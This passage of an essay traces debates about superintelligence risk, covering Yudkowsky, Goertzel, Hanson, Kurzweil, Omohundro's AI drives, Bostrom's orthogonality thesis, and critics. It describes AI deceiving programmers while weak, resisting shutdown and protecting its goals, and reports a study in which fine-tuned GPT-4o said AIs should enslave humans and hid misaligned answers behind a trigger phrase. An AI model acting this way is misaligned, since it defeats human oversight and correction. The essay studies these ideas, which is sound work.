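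A perfect concept of a smile would not be enough either. Yudkowsky wrote that while the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design would seem to work. Once it was strong enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A reader added in a comment that the machine would gain very little from its early smiles compared with those it could produce later, so its main reason to behave well while it was weak would be to fool the programmers.

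Hibbard's proposal would remove the worry if the machine's idea of happiness matched what people would endorse in situations nobody has labelled, including those the machine creates, and if the machine pursued happiness rather than the signs of it. Yudkowsky's argument shows that training examples cannot guarantee this, but not that every learner will get it wrong, because that depends on the learner's inductive bias.

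### Bringing up an AI

Ben Goertzel spent these years trying to build a general intelligence, first at the company Webmind and then with the systems Novamente and OpenCog. Yudkowsky (2000) reported in *`friendly AI' research* that Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to grow slowly and to work within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least to persuade him to design for rapid growth as a precaution.

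Goertzel (2004) made the upbringing argument in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. ("Transcension" was his broader term for a Singularity, and it included one that came slowly.) He proposed to bring up a "baby AI" by talking to it, setting it an example and scolding it when it did badly. Unlike parents, the builders would also spend much of their time studying and modifying its brain. He wanted to build values into the machine's structure as well. Novamente consisted of many semi-independent processes, and he planned to reward each one for finding new patterns and for ideas that tended to make the system happy.

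Goertzel thought a rule such as "be nice to humans" was too specific to survive if the machine kept rewriting itself. He expected abstract principles to last longer and chose three: joy, growth and choice. This resembles Yudkowsky's 1998 belief that arbitrary goals fade with each redesign, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2001 argument that a machine protects whatever goals it has, specific or not. Goertzel called his view a strong feeling and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying systems.

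Even an AI with a perfect upbringing might not reassure someone who fears human extinction. Goertzel admitted that a machine devoted only to joy and growth would probably not keep the human race going. He added choice as a third value to protect people, but the machine would weigh it against the other two. When wills conflicted, it would side with whoever's choice led to more happiness and growth. He wrote that he had a strong bias towards humanity's survival and would never act against his own species. He also wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of these three values mattered more than whether the human race continued for millions of years.

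Unlike Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, Goertzel's included a point at which people could stop. Researchers would study AIs below human level as quickly as they could while being careful, and explain the results to the public. If self-modifying AI then looked too dangerous, the researchers would build what he called a Singularity Steward, an AI somewhat cleverer than people and designed not to improve itself, which would prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology. He conceded that this would mean monitoring everyone, perhaps even their thoughts.

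By 2010 Goertzel was on friendly terms with the Singularity Institute but tired of its supporters. He had held the title of director of research there when it helped to fund OpenCog, and he was still an adviser. But when he blogged about his work, readers told him that they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to them. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He said that he had never found a clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from things he had heard and read:

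1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly diverge from them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a sudden runaway growth in its intelligence is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless that growth starts from a provably Friendly design, it will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

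Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but not convincing. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that runaway growth was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, which he expected to happen gradually. On the fourth premise, he thought nobody could estimate the odds before experimenting with early systems.

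He was equally doubtful about proofs. A proof would apply to a mathematical model of a computer, and physicists might revise the laws that connect the model to a real machine. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise goal, either. He had sketched one design that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

His reply on fragile values misses part of the worry. The smiley-face argument is mainly about builders who think they have installed human values but have installed something else, rather than about an AI that starts with human values and drifts. Human cultures differ from one another far less than any of them differs from an AI that wants molecular smiles. On the other hand, nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random, so we can infer little from the first premise about what careful builders would produce.

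Goertzel agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the step from "possible" to "highly likely". He worried most about malicious people using early versions for destruction. His objection is a fair complaint against readers who were sure he would kill everyone. It is a weaker reason for going ahead, because a risk to everyone's life can justify considerable caution well before it becomes likely. His other reason for going ahead was the delay argument, and he suggested, half joking, that people who held AI back were killing his grandmother.

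Goertzel proposed to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot servants, study their ethics and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause or build an "AGI Nanny", the Steward under a new name. This plan removes the worry if AI grows slowly enough to study, if what people learn from the toddlers also holds for more advanced AI, and if people will stop when the results are bad. *Magical Categories* had challenged the second condition two years earlier. Goertzel's plan to look inside the machine is a better defence than watching how it behaves, if the builders can understand what they see. He undermined the third condition himself when he wrote, near the end of the essay, that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily.

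The two sides still had much in common. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, began a public exchange with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with Muehlhauser's list of beliefs they seemed to share: that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, that people can enhance themselves by merging with technology, and that humanity is on a risky course.

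### How fast an AI would grow

In a May 2003 message that Hibbard quotes, Goertzel had identified the main source of disagreement. Some people expected a hard takeoff, in which a self-improving AI suddenly leaves humans far behind. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which people approach true AI gradually. Careful review and regulation make sense in a soft takeoff, but a hard one leaves no time for them. Goertzel expected something in between, which he said was not very reassuring.

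An invented example shows how much the upbringing argument depends on slow growth. Suppose builders need three months for each round of finding and fixing faults in an AI's values, and each round removes half of the remaining faults. If the machine takes five years to grow from child to genius, they can complete 20 rounds, which leaves about one fault in a million. If it takes a week, they can't finish one. But this calculation holds only if the builders can see the faults. A fault that appears only once the machine is powerful will survive all 20 rounds, so slow growth is necessary for the argument but not sufficient.

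The longest argument about speed took place in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list. Hanson estimated from economic history that the human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. Hanson therefore expected AI to change the world quickly, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together, as it had before, without any single project taking over.

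Hanson reasoned that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that most of what makes a mind capable is its large stock of detailed knowledge. No small team can produce all that by itself. Innovations also leak out, and a project that trades and shares with others will usually beat one that works alone. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools helped it make better tools, which helped it make still better ones. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had pursued much the same idea, and his laboratory did not take over the world, though his work was enormously influential.

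Yudkowsky replied that none of these cases involved full feedback, because people have improved their tools and science for centuries but always with the same brains. An AI could improve its own intelligence, and he thought a trend measured while human brains stayed fixed could not predict what would happen then. He cited human evolution as evidence that a modest change in design had produced an enormous change in ability. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and took a few million years to evolve, a short time by evolutionary standards, yet humans have gone to the Moon.

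He also compared an AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Very little happened until the pile reached a critical size. After that, each neutron led on average to slightly more than one new neutron, and the reaction sustained itself. Improvements to an AI might lead to further improvements in the same way. The comparison shows how a slow build-up could end in a sudden change, but not whether AI has such a threshold or where it is. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on abstract ideas that nobody had tested on past cases. Yudkowsky answered that there were no past cases of this kind to test them on.

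Neither side could prove its case with the evidence of 2008. But even if Hanson was right, only part of the worry would go away. If many AIs grow up together, no single flawed machine can seize everything, and a machine that behaves badly has rivals that may want to stop it. The economy might still double every month, far too fast for Hibbard's agency or Goertzel's public discussion to keep up. Humans would then be a small, slow part of the economy and would depend on the AIs to keep respecting their lives and property. Hanson trusted law more than shared values to protect them. He thought that if the AIs needed the law to keep peace among themselves, they would be reluctant to weaken it by robbing humans. That seems reasonable as long as the AIs cannot agree to exclude humans from the law's protection.

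### Joining the machines

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had contributed to the Immortality Institute's book, came closer than Hibbard or Goertzel to hoping that strong AI would leave little to fear. Goertzel thought Kurzweil played down how radical the Singularity would be. In 2004 he wrote that Kurzweil sometimes seemed to picture a world much like the present one, but with better gadgets and no death, disease, poverty or madness.

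Kurzweil made his case most fully in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and dated the Singularity to 2045. Between those dates, tiny robots would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect its neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's mind would stay roughly as it is while the artificial part kept growing, and by the 2040s most human thinking would take place in the artificial part. This is the merger argument, in which the people of the future would themselves be the superintelligences.

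The book also has a long chapter on dangers, in which Kurzweil wrote that there could be no absolute protection against hostile AI. He thought no purely technical defence would work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round the precautions of a lesser one. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2001 and concluded that builders must get the AI's goals right. Kurzweil instead trusted an open market, where people would accept or reject each small step, to give the technology widely shared human values. He expected strong AI to grow out of many separate projects and become part of people's bodies and brains, and argued that it would reflect our values "because it will be us".

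Merging people with AI would remove the worry only if the connections to the brain were ready before an independent AI became powerful. That order is far from certain, because a team building an AI can try a new design in an afternoon, while brain surgery has to be safe for the patient. The person's values also have to survive the merger. If nearly all of a person's thinking takes place in artificial parts, those parts may decide what the person wants, so somebody has to design them well. Human beings also already do terrible things to each other, and a cruel person with a vastly enlarged mind would be much more dangerous. Anyone who refused the implants or could not afford them would still live among superintelligences and have to hope that they were kind.

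The market helps less than Kurzweil suggests. Buyers reject products that visibly harm them, but they are poor judges of a danger that appears only at the end. Hibbard had already pointed out that the owners of the largest machines would want those machines to serve profit.

### An objection from outside

Dale Carrico thought that the optimists and the worriers were making the same mistake. He taught rhetoric at the University of California at Berkeley and knew many transhumanists well, as a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where James Hughes was executive director. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, argued that transhumanists' three great hopes, superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, were God's traditional attributes restated in technical terms. Each hope, he said, turned a real political matter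 (sound knowledge, health care that people consent to, or common wealth) into a promise of transcendence.

Carrico (2007) also objected for a practical reason. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, he wrote that these small groups deserved attention because powerful interests could easily use their ideas. He argued that talk of a coming superintelligence favoured rule by experts over democratic debate and stirred up strong feelings when people needed to think clearly. The P2P Foundation page *The necessary critique of transhumanism* quotes him describing those feelings as panic, when people wrongly think themselves powerless, and greed, when they wrongly think themselves all-powerful.

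Two days before that first post, Carrico had quarreled with Michael Anissimov, who was defending the Singularity Institute, and listed the software problems he thought deserved attention: malicious programs spreading over networks, automated weapons, one-sided surveillance and the manipulation of data. He feared that stories about good and bad "Robot Gods" would draw money away from these problems. If the institute ever came close to building its machine, he expected the authorities to shut it down and jail the people involved. He thought only corporations and armed forces would have both the resources and the permission to build one, so he argued that people serious about the danger should oppose secret military budgets and support international agreements on automated weapons.

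This is close to Hibbard's view that wealthy organisations will decide what AI is for, although Carrico dismissed Hibbard's kind of forecast. It is also useful advice for someone who fears superintelligence, because limits on automated weapons would be worth having whether or not that fear is justified.

Whether the rest of the criticism succeeds depends on how likely superintelligence is, which Carrico was reluctant to discuss. In the quarrel with Anissimov, he said he did not claim to be certain that superintelligence would never come. But earlier that month, in the comments under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), he had put the chances of two routes to it, deliberate construction and evolution from computer viruses, so close to zero that comparing them was pointless. If he was right, both worrying about superintelligence and hoping for it were a waste of time. If the chance was even a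 few per cent, present problems would not be a reason to ignore it. A commenter who called himself Utilitarian made a similar point about asteroids, writing that governments had put off looking for dangerous ones because they waited for more certainty than the size of the danger called for.

Some transhumanists accepted part of the criticism. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed with Carrico that exaggeration and talk of inevitability were nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denied that transhumanism depended on them. The views of Hibbard and Goertzel partly support Cannon's claim, since both hoped for superhuman machines but neither thought a good outcome was inevitable.

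## 2006 to 2014: the general argument that intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument dealt with one design, so Hibbard could answer it by changing the design. The draft that provoked their quarrel, Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), also contained a more general argument about what anyone can infer from a machine's intelligence alone. Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. When he announced the draft, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from "Creating Friendly AI" to it. Oxford University Press published the paper in 2008, in a collection on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited.

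### The space of possible minds

People usually predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because all human brains share one basic design. The term "artificial intelligence" covers every mind that anyone could build, and human minds are a tiny part of that range. Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that any creature would notice, apparently without asking why a giant insect would be attracted to a human. Yudkowsky's own convergence argument of 1996 had much the same fault, because he treated goodness as compelling in itself and didn't ask what sort of mind it had to compel.

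He also gave a counting argument. A trillion bits can describe 2 to the power of a trillion different designs. Any one of them could disprove the claim that all minds of this size are kind, or prove the claim that at least one is. So people should distrust any claim about what all AIs will do, including the claim that they will all be hostile. But the count doesn't show which designs people are likely to build, and those may all fall within a small part of the range.

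Yudkowsky called another common mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Someone observes that cleverer minds can make larger cheesecakes, concludes that a superintelligence could make one the size of a city, and predicts a future full of enormous cheesecakes. He objects, in a passage preserved in LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, that this "leaps directly from capability to actuality" and leaves out motive. Many immortalists' hopes also left out motive. A superintelligence could probably cure ageing, but it will do so only if its goals give it a reason to. Predicting that AI will wipe out humanity because it could is the same mistake, so a pessimist needs to explain where a motive for doing harm would come from.

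### Why a chess robot would protect itself

Steve Omohundro, who ran a small company in Palo Alto called Self-Aware Systems, offered an explanation that does not depend on malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. He presented the paper in Memphis at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, whose proceedings Goertzel helped to edit.

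In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess robot could be harmful. He was replying to the previous speaker, who had discussed military robots and suggested that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. By this definition, a goal of playing chess leads to the same subgoals that Yudkowsky had listed in 2001. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has reasons to redesign itself, protect its goal and acquire more computers and energy. Its goal includes no concern for who owns those resources, and Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

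Omohundro also drew on economics to argue that self-improving machines would all come to resemble the same ideal agent. Suppose a machine would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up energy without improving its position. An agent that avoids every such loss behaves as if it always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Rivals in markets and in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a machine that can study its own design could look for all of its weaknesses in advance and remove them.

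In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) was not convinced that this pressure is so general. Someone who never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and getting rid of them takes effort. This objection doesn't apply to the chess robot's reasons for protecting itself, because they require only that it can foresee the results of its actions, not that it is perfectly consistent.

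Like Yudkowsky, Omohundro did not expect restraints to work. If builders gave a robot a sort of nausea at the idea of changing its own code, for example, it could build another machine to run the improved version. He thought builders should concentrate on giving AI systems good goals.

He also listed cases where a machine would willingly change its goals. It might have a goal that refers to its own goals, or it might delete a rarely used part of a goal because storing that part takes too much memory. The most interesting case, from Carl Shulman, is a machine that gives itself a taste for revenge and lets others see it. This may deter them from attacking, even though taking revenge would use up resources.

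Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objected to the chess example in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions that it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which consider only chess moves, however well they play, and never ways to stop an operator reaching the plug. Omohundro's argument therefore covers only machines that plan actions in the real world and understand that they are part of it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following the argument, although members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to protest. The logic is easy to follow for anyone who already assumes that the robot knows about its own off switch, but the Utrecht critics were questioning that assumption.

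### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom separates the question of which goals an intelligent machine can have from the question of what it will do to achieve them. His orthogonality thesis answers the first. He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, along the other, and claims that nearly every point represents a possible agent. There are exceptions because, for example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

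By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis depends heavily on this definition, because a method of searching for good plans can usually take any goal as its input. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, supports a narrower version of the thesis with the example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every way the world might work that a computer could simulate, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Changing the reward leaves the rest of the model the same. Armstrong also argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can build one with any goal. This is a stronger claim, because the methods that work in practice might favour some goals over others.

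The thesis is close to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to outweigh them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

His answer to the second question is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five and gives exceptions to each:

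| Intermediate aim | Why it helps with most final goals | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal would do just as well |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Others will trust it only if it visibly adopts a new goal |
| Greater intelligence | It will make better decisions | It can rely on expert advice more cheaply |
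| Better technology | It gets more of what it wants from the same materials | Development would cost more than it gains |
| More resources | It can do more, and keep reserves | Rivals already hold them, or the cost of taking them is too high |

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. An AI could resist being shut down for the same reason, without fearing death.

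### Thirty-two paperclips

An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible obviously has a use for more metal. Bostrom therefore also considers the limited goal of making 32 paperclips. Once the AI has made them, it would seem to have no reason to do anything else.

But the machine can't be completely sure that it has succeeded. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent certain that it has made 32 good paperclips, and that each inspection removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt (invented figures). The first inspection raises its confidence to 99.99 per cent and the second to 99.999 per cent. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and if nothing else matters to the machine, even a minute gain is worth having. It might look at the paperclips again, then build better instruments, then build a larger computer to search for errors in its own reasoning. Because the checking would never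 end, it would always have a reason to keep people away from the paperclips and from its off switch.

The machine would stop if each inspection counted against its goal by a small amount, such as 0.005 percentage points of confidence. The first two inspections would still be worthwhile, because they gain 0.09 and 0.009 points, but the third would gain only 0.0009, so the machine would then leave the paperclips alone. Bostrom acknowledges this by assuming in his example that the extra work has no relevant downside for the agent.

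This is encouraging, because it means that giving an AI a goal does not inevitably make it dangerous. But the builders have to make the machine count the right losses. If it counts electricity but not people's privacy, it will save electricity and fill their homes with cameras. To count everything that people would mind losing, it would need something close to a full account of human values, and supplying that account was the original difficulty.

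### From possible harm to likely harm

The orthogonality thesis is a claim only about which minds are possible. If it is true, we cannot infer from a machine's high intelligence whether it will behave well or badly. Good behaviour is possible, but something besides intelligence has to produce it. Bostrom also thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering.

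Someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely, and not only possible, therefore needs several further premises:

- People will build a superintelligence that pursues long-term goals in the world, as opposed to one that only answers questions, for instance.
- Its goals will differ in some important way from anything people would endorse, because good goals are hard to install or because the builders want something else.
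- No cost or limit within those goals will make it stop at a harmless point.
- It will become so powerful that neither people nor other AIs can stop it.
- It will achieve more of what it wants by acting against people than by cooperating with them.

All five premises are open to dispute. Hanson, for example, thought many AIs would develop together and none would take over. If someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe by this route is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. The pessimist has to multiply probabilities just as the optimist does, but can justify worry without showing that catastrophe is likely. A 33 per cent chance that everyone dies would be terrible, and even a 3 per cent chance means about 250 million expected deaths among people now alive.

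In 2008 the AI researcher Mark Waser argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning that capable minds will tend to move towards it. Bostrom makes the same point that Yudkowsky had made in 2001, that an AI which cooperates only because it is useful will stop when it no longer is. For example, an AI calculating pi would turn on people as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. If several superintelligences of similar strength had to coexist, cooperation might stay useful to them for much longer, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would affect his argument.

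### Whether better reasoning brings better morals

Critics of orthogonality often start from a broader idea of intelligence, in which a mind that surpasses people at every kind of reasoning should also surpass them at moral reasoning. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suggest that this is still an unspoken assumption about AI. Some historical evidence supports the idea. Dung (2024), summarizing his work on the subject in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

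The philosopher Peter Railton gives a more detailed version. He points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, and suggests that people use closely connected processes to learn to notice what matters morally and what matters for knowledge. If the same is true of machines, an AI that learned to be generally intelligent would normally also learn to respond to moral considerations, and nobody could easily remove that response without damaging its other abilities. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since an immoral superintelligence would still be possible. But it would be unlikely, and people who worry about AI mainly want to know how likely it is.

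Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for worrying about AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". A machine that can outwit all of humanity is presumably intelligent in the broad sense. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a machine with broad intelligence should be able to ask whether its goal of making paperclips is worth pursuing. If it cannot, its intelligence is narrow, and it is no longer clear how it could overpower everyone.

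The German philosopher Leonard Dung replies to Müller and Cannon in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, published in *Analysis* in 2024. He grants that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human, but says the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips could conclude that this goal is morally worthless. It would still have no motive to change the goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. Dung also notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity even if it surpassed people in only a few strategically important fields. A machine with intelligence too narrow to question its goals could therefore still be dangerous, so Müller and Cannon's dilemma does not remove the worry.

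But people sometimes change what they live for after thinking about it, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody argues themselves out of. This is not very persuasive, because if people's final goals are that basic, kindness and cruelty are both just ways of pursuing them, and people can switch from one to the other.

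Dung's second answer is better. In reinforcement learning, designers choose the reward separately from the learning method, and the same method can make a system skilled at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever. So for these systems at least, skill and goal are independent. This gives Dung a good answer to Müller and Cannon, but only a partial one to Railton, because he leaves open whether designers could train the full range of real-world abilities using any reward they chose, which is what Railton's hypothesis concerns.

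The human evidence is also hard to apply to machines. Aaronson's scientists grew up among other people and had the emotions that lead most people to care about others. Their intelligence may have helped them act on that concern more wisely, but it doesn't follow that intelligence would create the concern in a machine that began without it.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought his two theses to a much larger audience. The philosopher Steve Petersen tried to turn the book's principles against it in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He described himself as playing devil's advocate, and worried that excessive caution would take money from starving people and delay an AI that could help them.

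He starts by asking what counts as a paperclip. An AI told to maximise paperclips needs to know whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap at a touch, and clips in a computer simulation. It also needs to know whether something is still a paperclip if there is no paper left to hold and nobody left to use it. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is.

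But learning seems to require a standard of success. If the AI corrects its goal to meet some other standard, that standard was its real goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is for the AI to look for the most coherent fit among its beliefs, its plans and the possible meanings of its goal, with all of them open to revision. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

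A coherent agent's goals also have to be consistent over time. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom had used this example to show that someone might be highly intelligent and still have irrational goals. Petersen answers with Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. On Bostrom's account, an intelligent agent protects its goals from change, but Hortense's goals seem to change when Tuesday begins and again when it ends.

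For software, the boundary of the self is vague. A program can copy itself or merge with others, so it has no deep reason to distinguish between a later version of itself and another agent with the same goals. The goal that each passes on to the next unites them. Petersen thinks a coherent AI would apply this to the past as well. It would see that it had received its goal from its human designers and would interpret the goal as they meant it, so it would make useful paperclips. Even if the designer was a mad scientist, she had inherited aims from other people, so the AI would find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It would then try to reconcile the goals of all creatures, and he thinks this may simply be what ethical reasoning is. He notes that this is close to Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

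Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He concedes that the argument may not work for a very simple goal. If someone could specify a paperclip's alloy, size and shape exactly, the AI would have nothing to learn about its goal, and people would still be in serious trouble.

The argument is weakest in its step from past to present. An AI could understand why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons, just as a person can know why his parents brought him up in a religion and still leave it. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the AI deferred to its makers' intentions because they had built it to regard its goals as guesses about those intentions. Petersen expects coherence alone to produce the same deference. Coherence also leaves much undecided. One AI might give everyone's wishes equal weight while another gave its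 owner's a thousand times more, and neither would contradict itself. Petersen himself mentions the objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be fully coherent.

He has a stronger argument about the period when an AI is still working out what its goal means. During that period, builders might be able to influence the outcome without writing down everything people value, but they would have to arrange this deliberately.

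### Why moral realism is not enough

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, it may seem that a superintelligence would discover these truths and live by them, as Yudkowsky once expected. Dung sets out the best version of this argument, which he takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. It is possible to know them, so a superintelligence would.
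3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be motivated to act morally.

The statement about motivation is called moral internalism, and the argument of 1996 had mostly assumed it. Many experts accept each of the main premises. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung points out, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

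Many internalists hold a weaker view. Some think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Others think that stronger motives can outweigh the moral one, so an AI that wanted to do right but wanted paperclips much more would still be unsafe.

But Dung argues that even the strongest internalism gives no protection. He imagines a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics, gives sound moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, because those would move him. They would have to say the same of a machine that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism affects how philosophers should describe the machine's words, but it doesn't prevent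 the machine from killing people.

An internalist could answer that such a machine lacks moral knowledge, so it falls short of superintelligence in at least one field. Bostrom had already allowed in 2012 that there may be moral facts which motivate anyone who fully understands them, and that an agent unable to understand them is not fully rational. But such an agent could still be superb at prediction and planning, the abilities that determine what it can do to people. To rescue the argument, the internalist would have to show that a machine cannot acquire these abilities without moral understanding. That claim is much the same as Railton's hypothesis about learning, and settling it would require evidence about how minds develop.

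Moral realism alone is even less of a guarantee. A murderer can know the objective facts about poisons as well as a doctor does. For moral facts to make AI safe, the AI has to be able to discover them and care about them enough to act on them against its other goals. The facts also have to favour human survival. Dung notes that if human extinction were morally good, a moral superintelligence might bring it about, and people probably ought not to resist. Yudkowsky had accepted that possibility in 2000.

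## 2023 to 2026: what capable AI systems show about the claim

For most of this debate, nobody could check whether AI systems behave better as they become more capable, because the systems being debated did not exist. Researchers can now test parts of the arguments on real systems, mostly large language models. Companies first train these models to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, then to follow instructions and complete tasks.

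There is no agreement that any current AI system is strong AI, or even on the way to it. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, the futurist John Smart writes that AI crossed the long-awaited threshold of improving itself in February 2026, when OpenAI said that one of its models had contributed to its own design. Max More was less impressed a month earlier, arguing, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), that language models were running out of good training data, had done nothing truly new and might not be the design that leads to superintelligence.

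We can examine how AI systems behave before people agree about that. If greater ability leads to better conduct, systems this capable might already show some of the effect. But this evidence could not refute the view that the effect begins only far above human level. Yudkowsky held that view in 1998, when he imagined a point past which justified goals were certain to win.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

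In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on 6,000 short examples. In each, a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole, without any warning about it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. In some, the model said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave almost no such answers.

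The bad code alone did not cause this broad effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same code but changed the requests so that people asked for insecure programs to use in a security class. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen only good behavior.

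Railton suggested that moral learning and general learning are closely connected, and this result slightly supports him. Training the model to write insecure code also affected its conduct in other areas, and teaching a model to be decent in one area may likewise improve it in others. The result also shows how easily developers could accidentally spoil a model's conduct while leaving it capable. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued that human-like hostility would not appear in source code by chance, but he had given little attention to machines that learn by imitation, as language models do from text that includes many villains.

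The implications for superintelligence are less clear. The researchers mostly measured what the model wrote in reply to questions, and a program that writes about enslaving people may have no lasting aim of doing so. Evidence about actions came only with more capable systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

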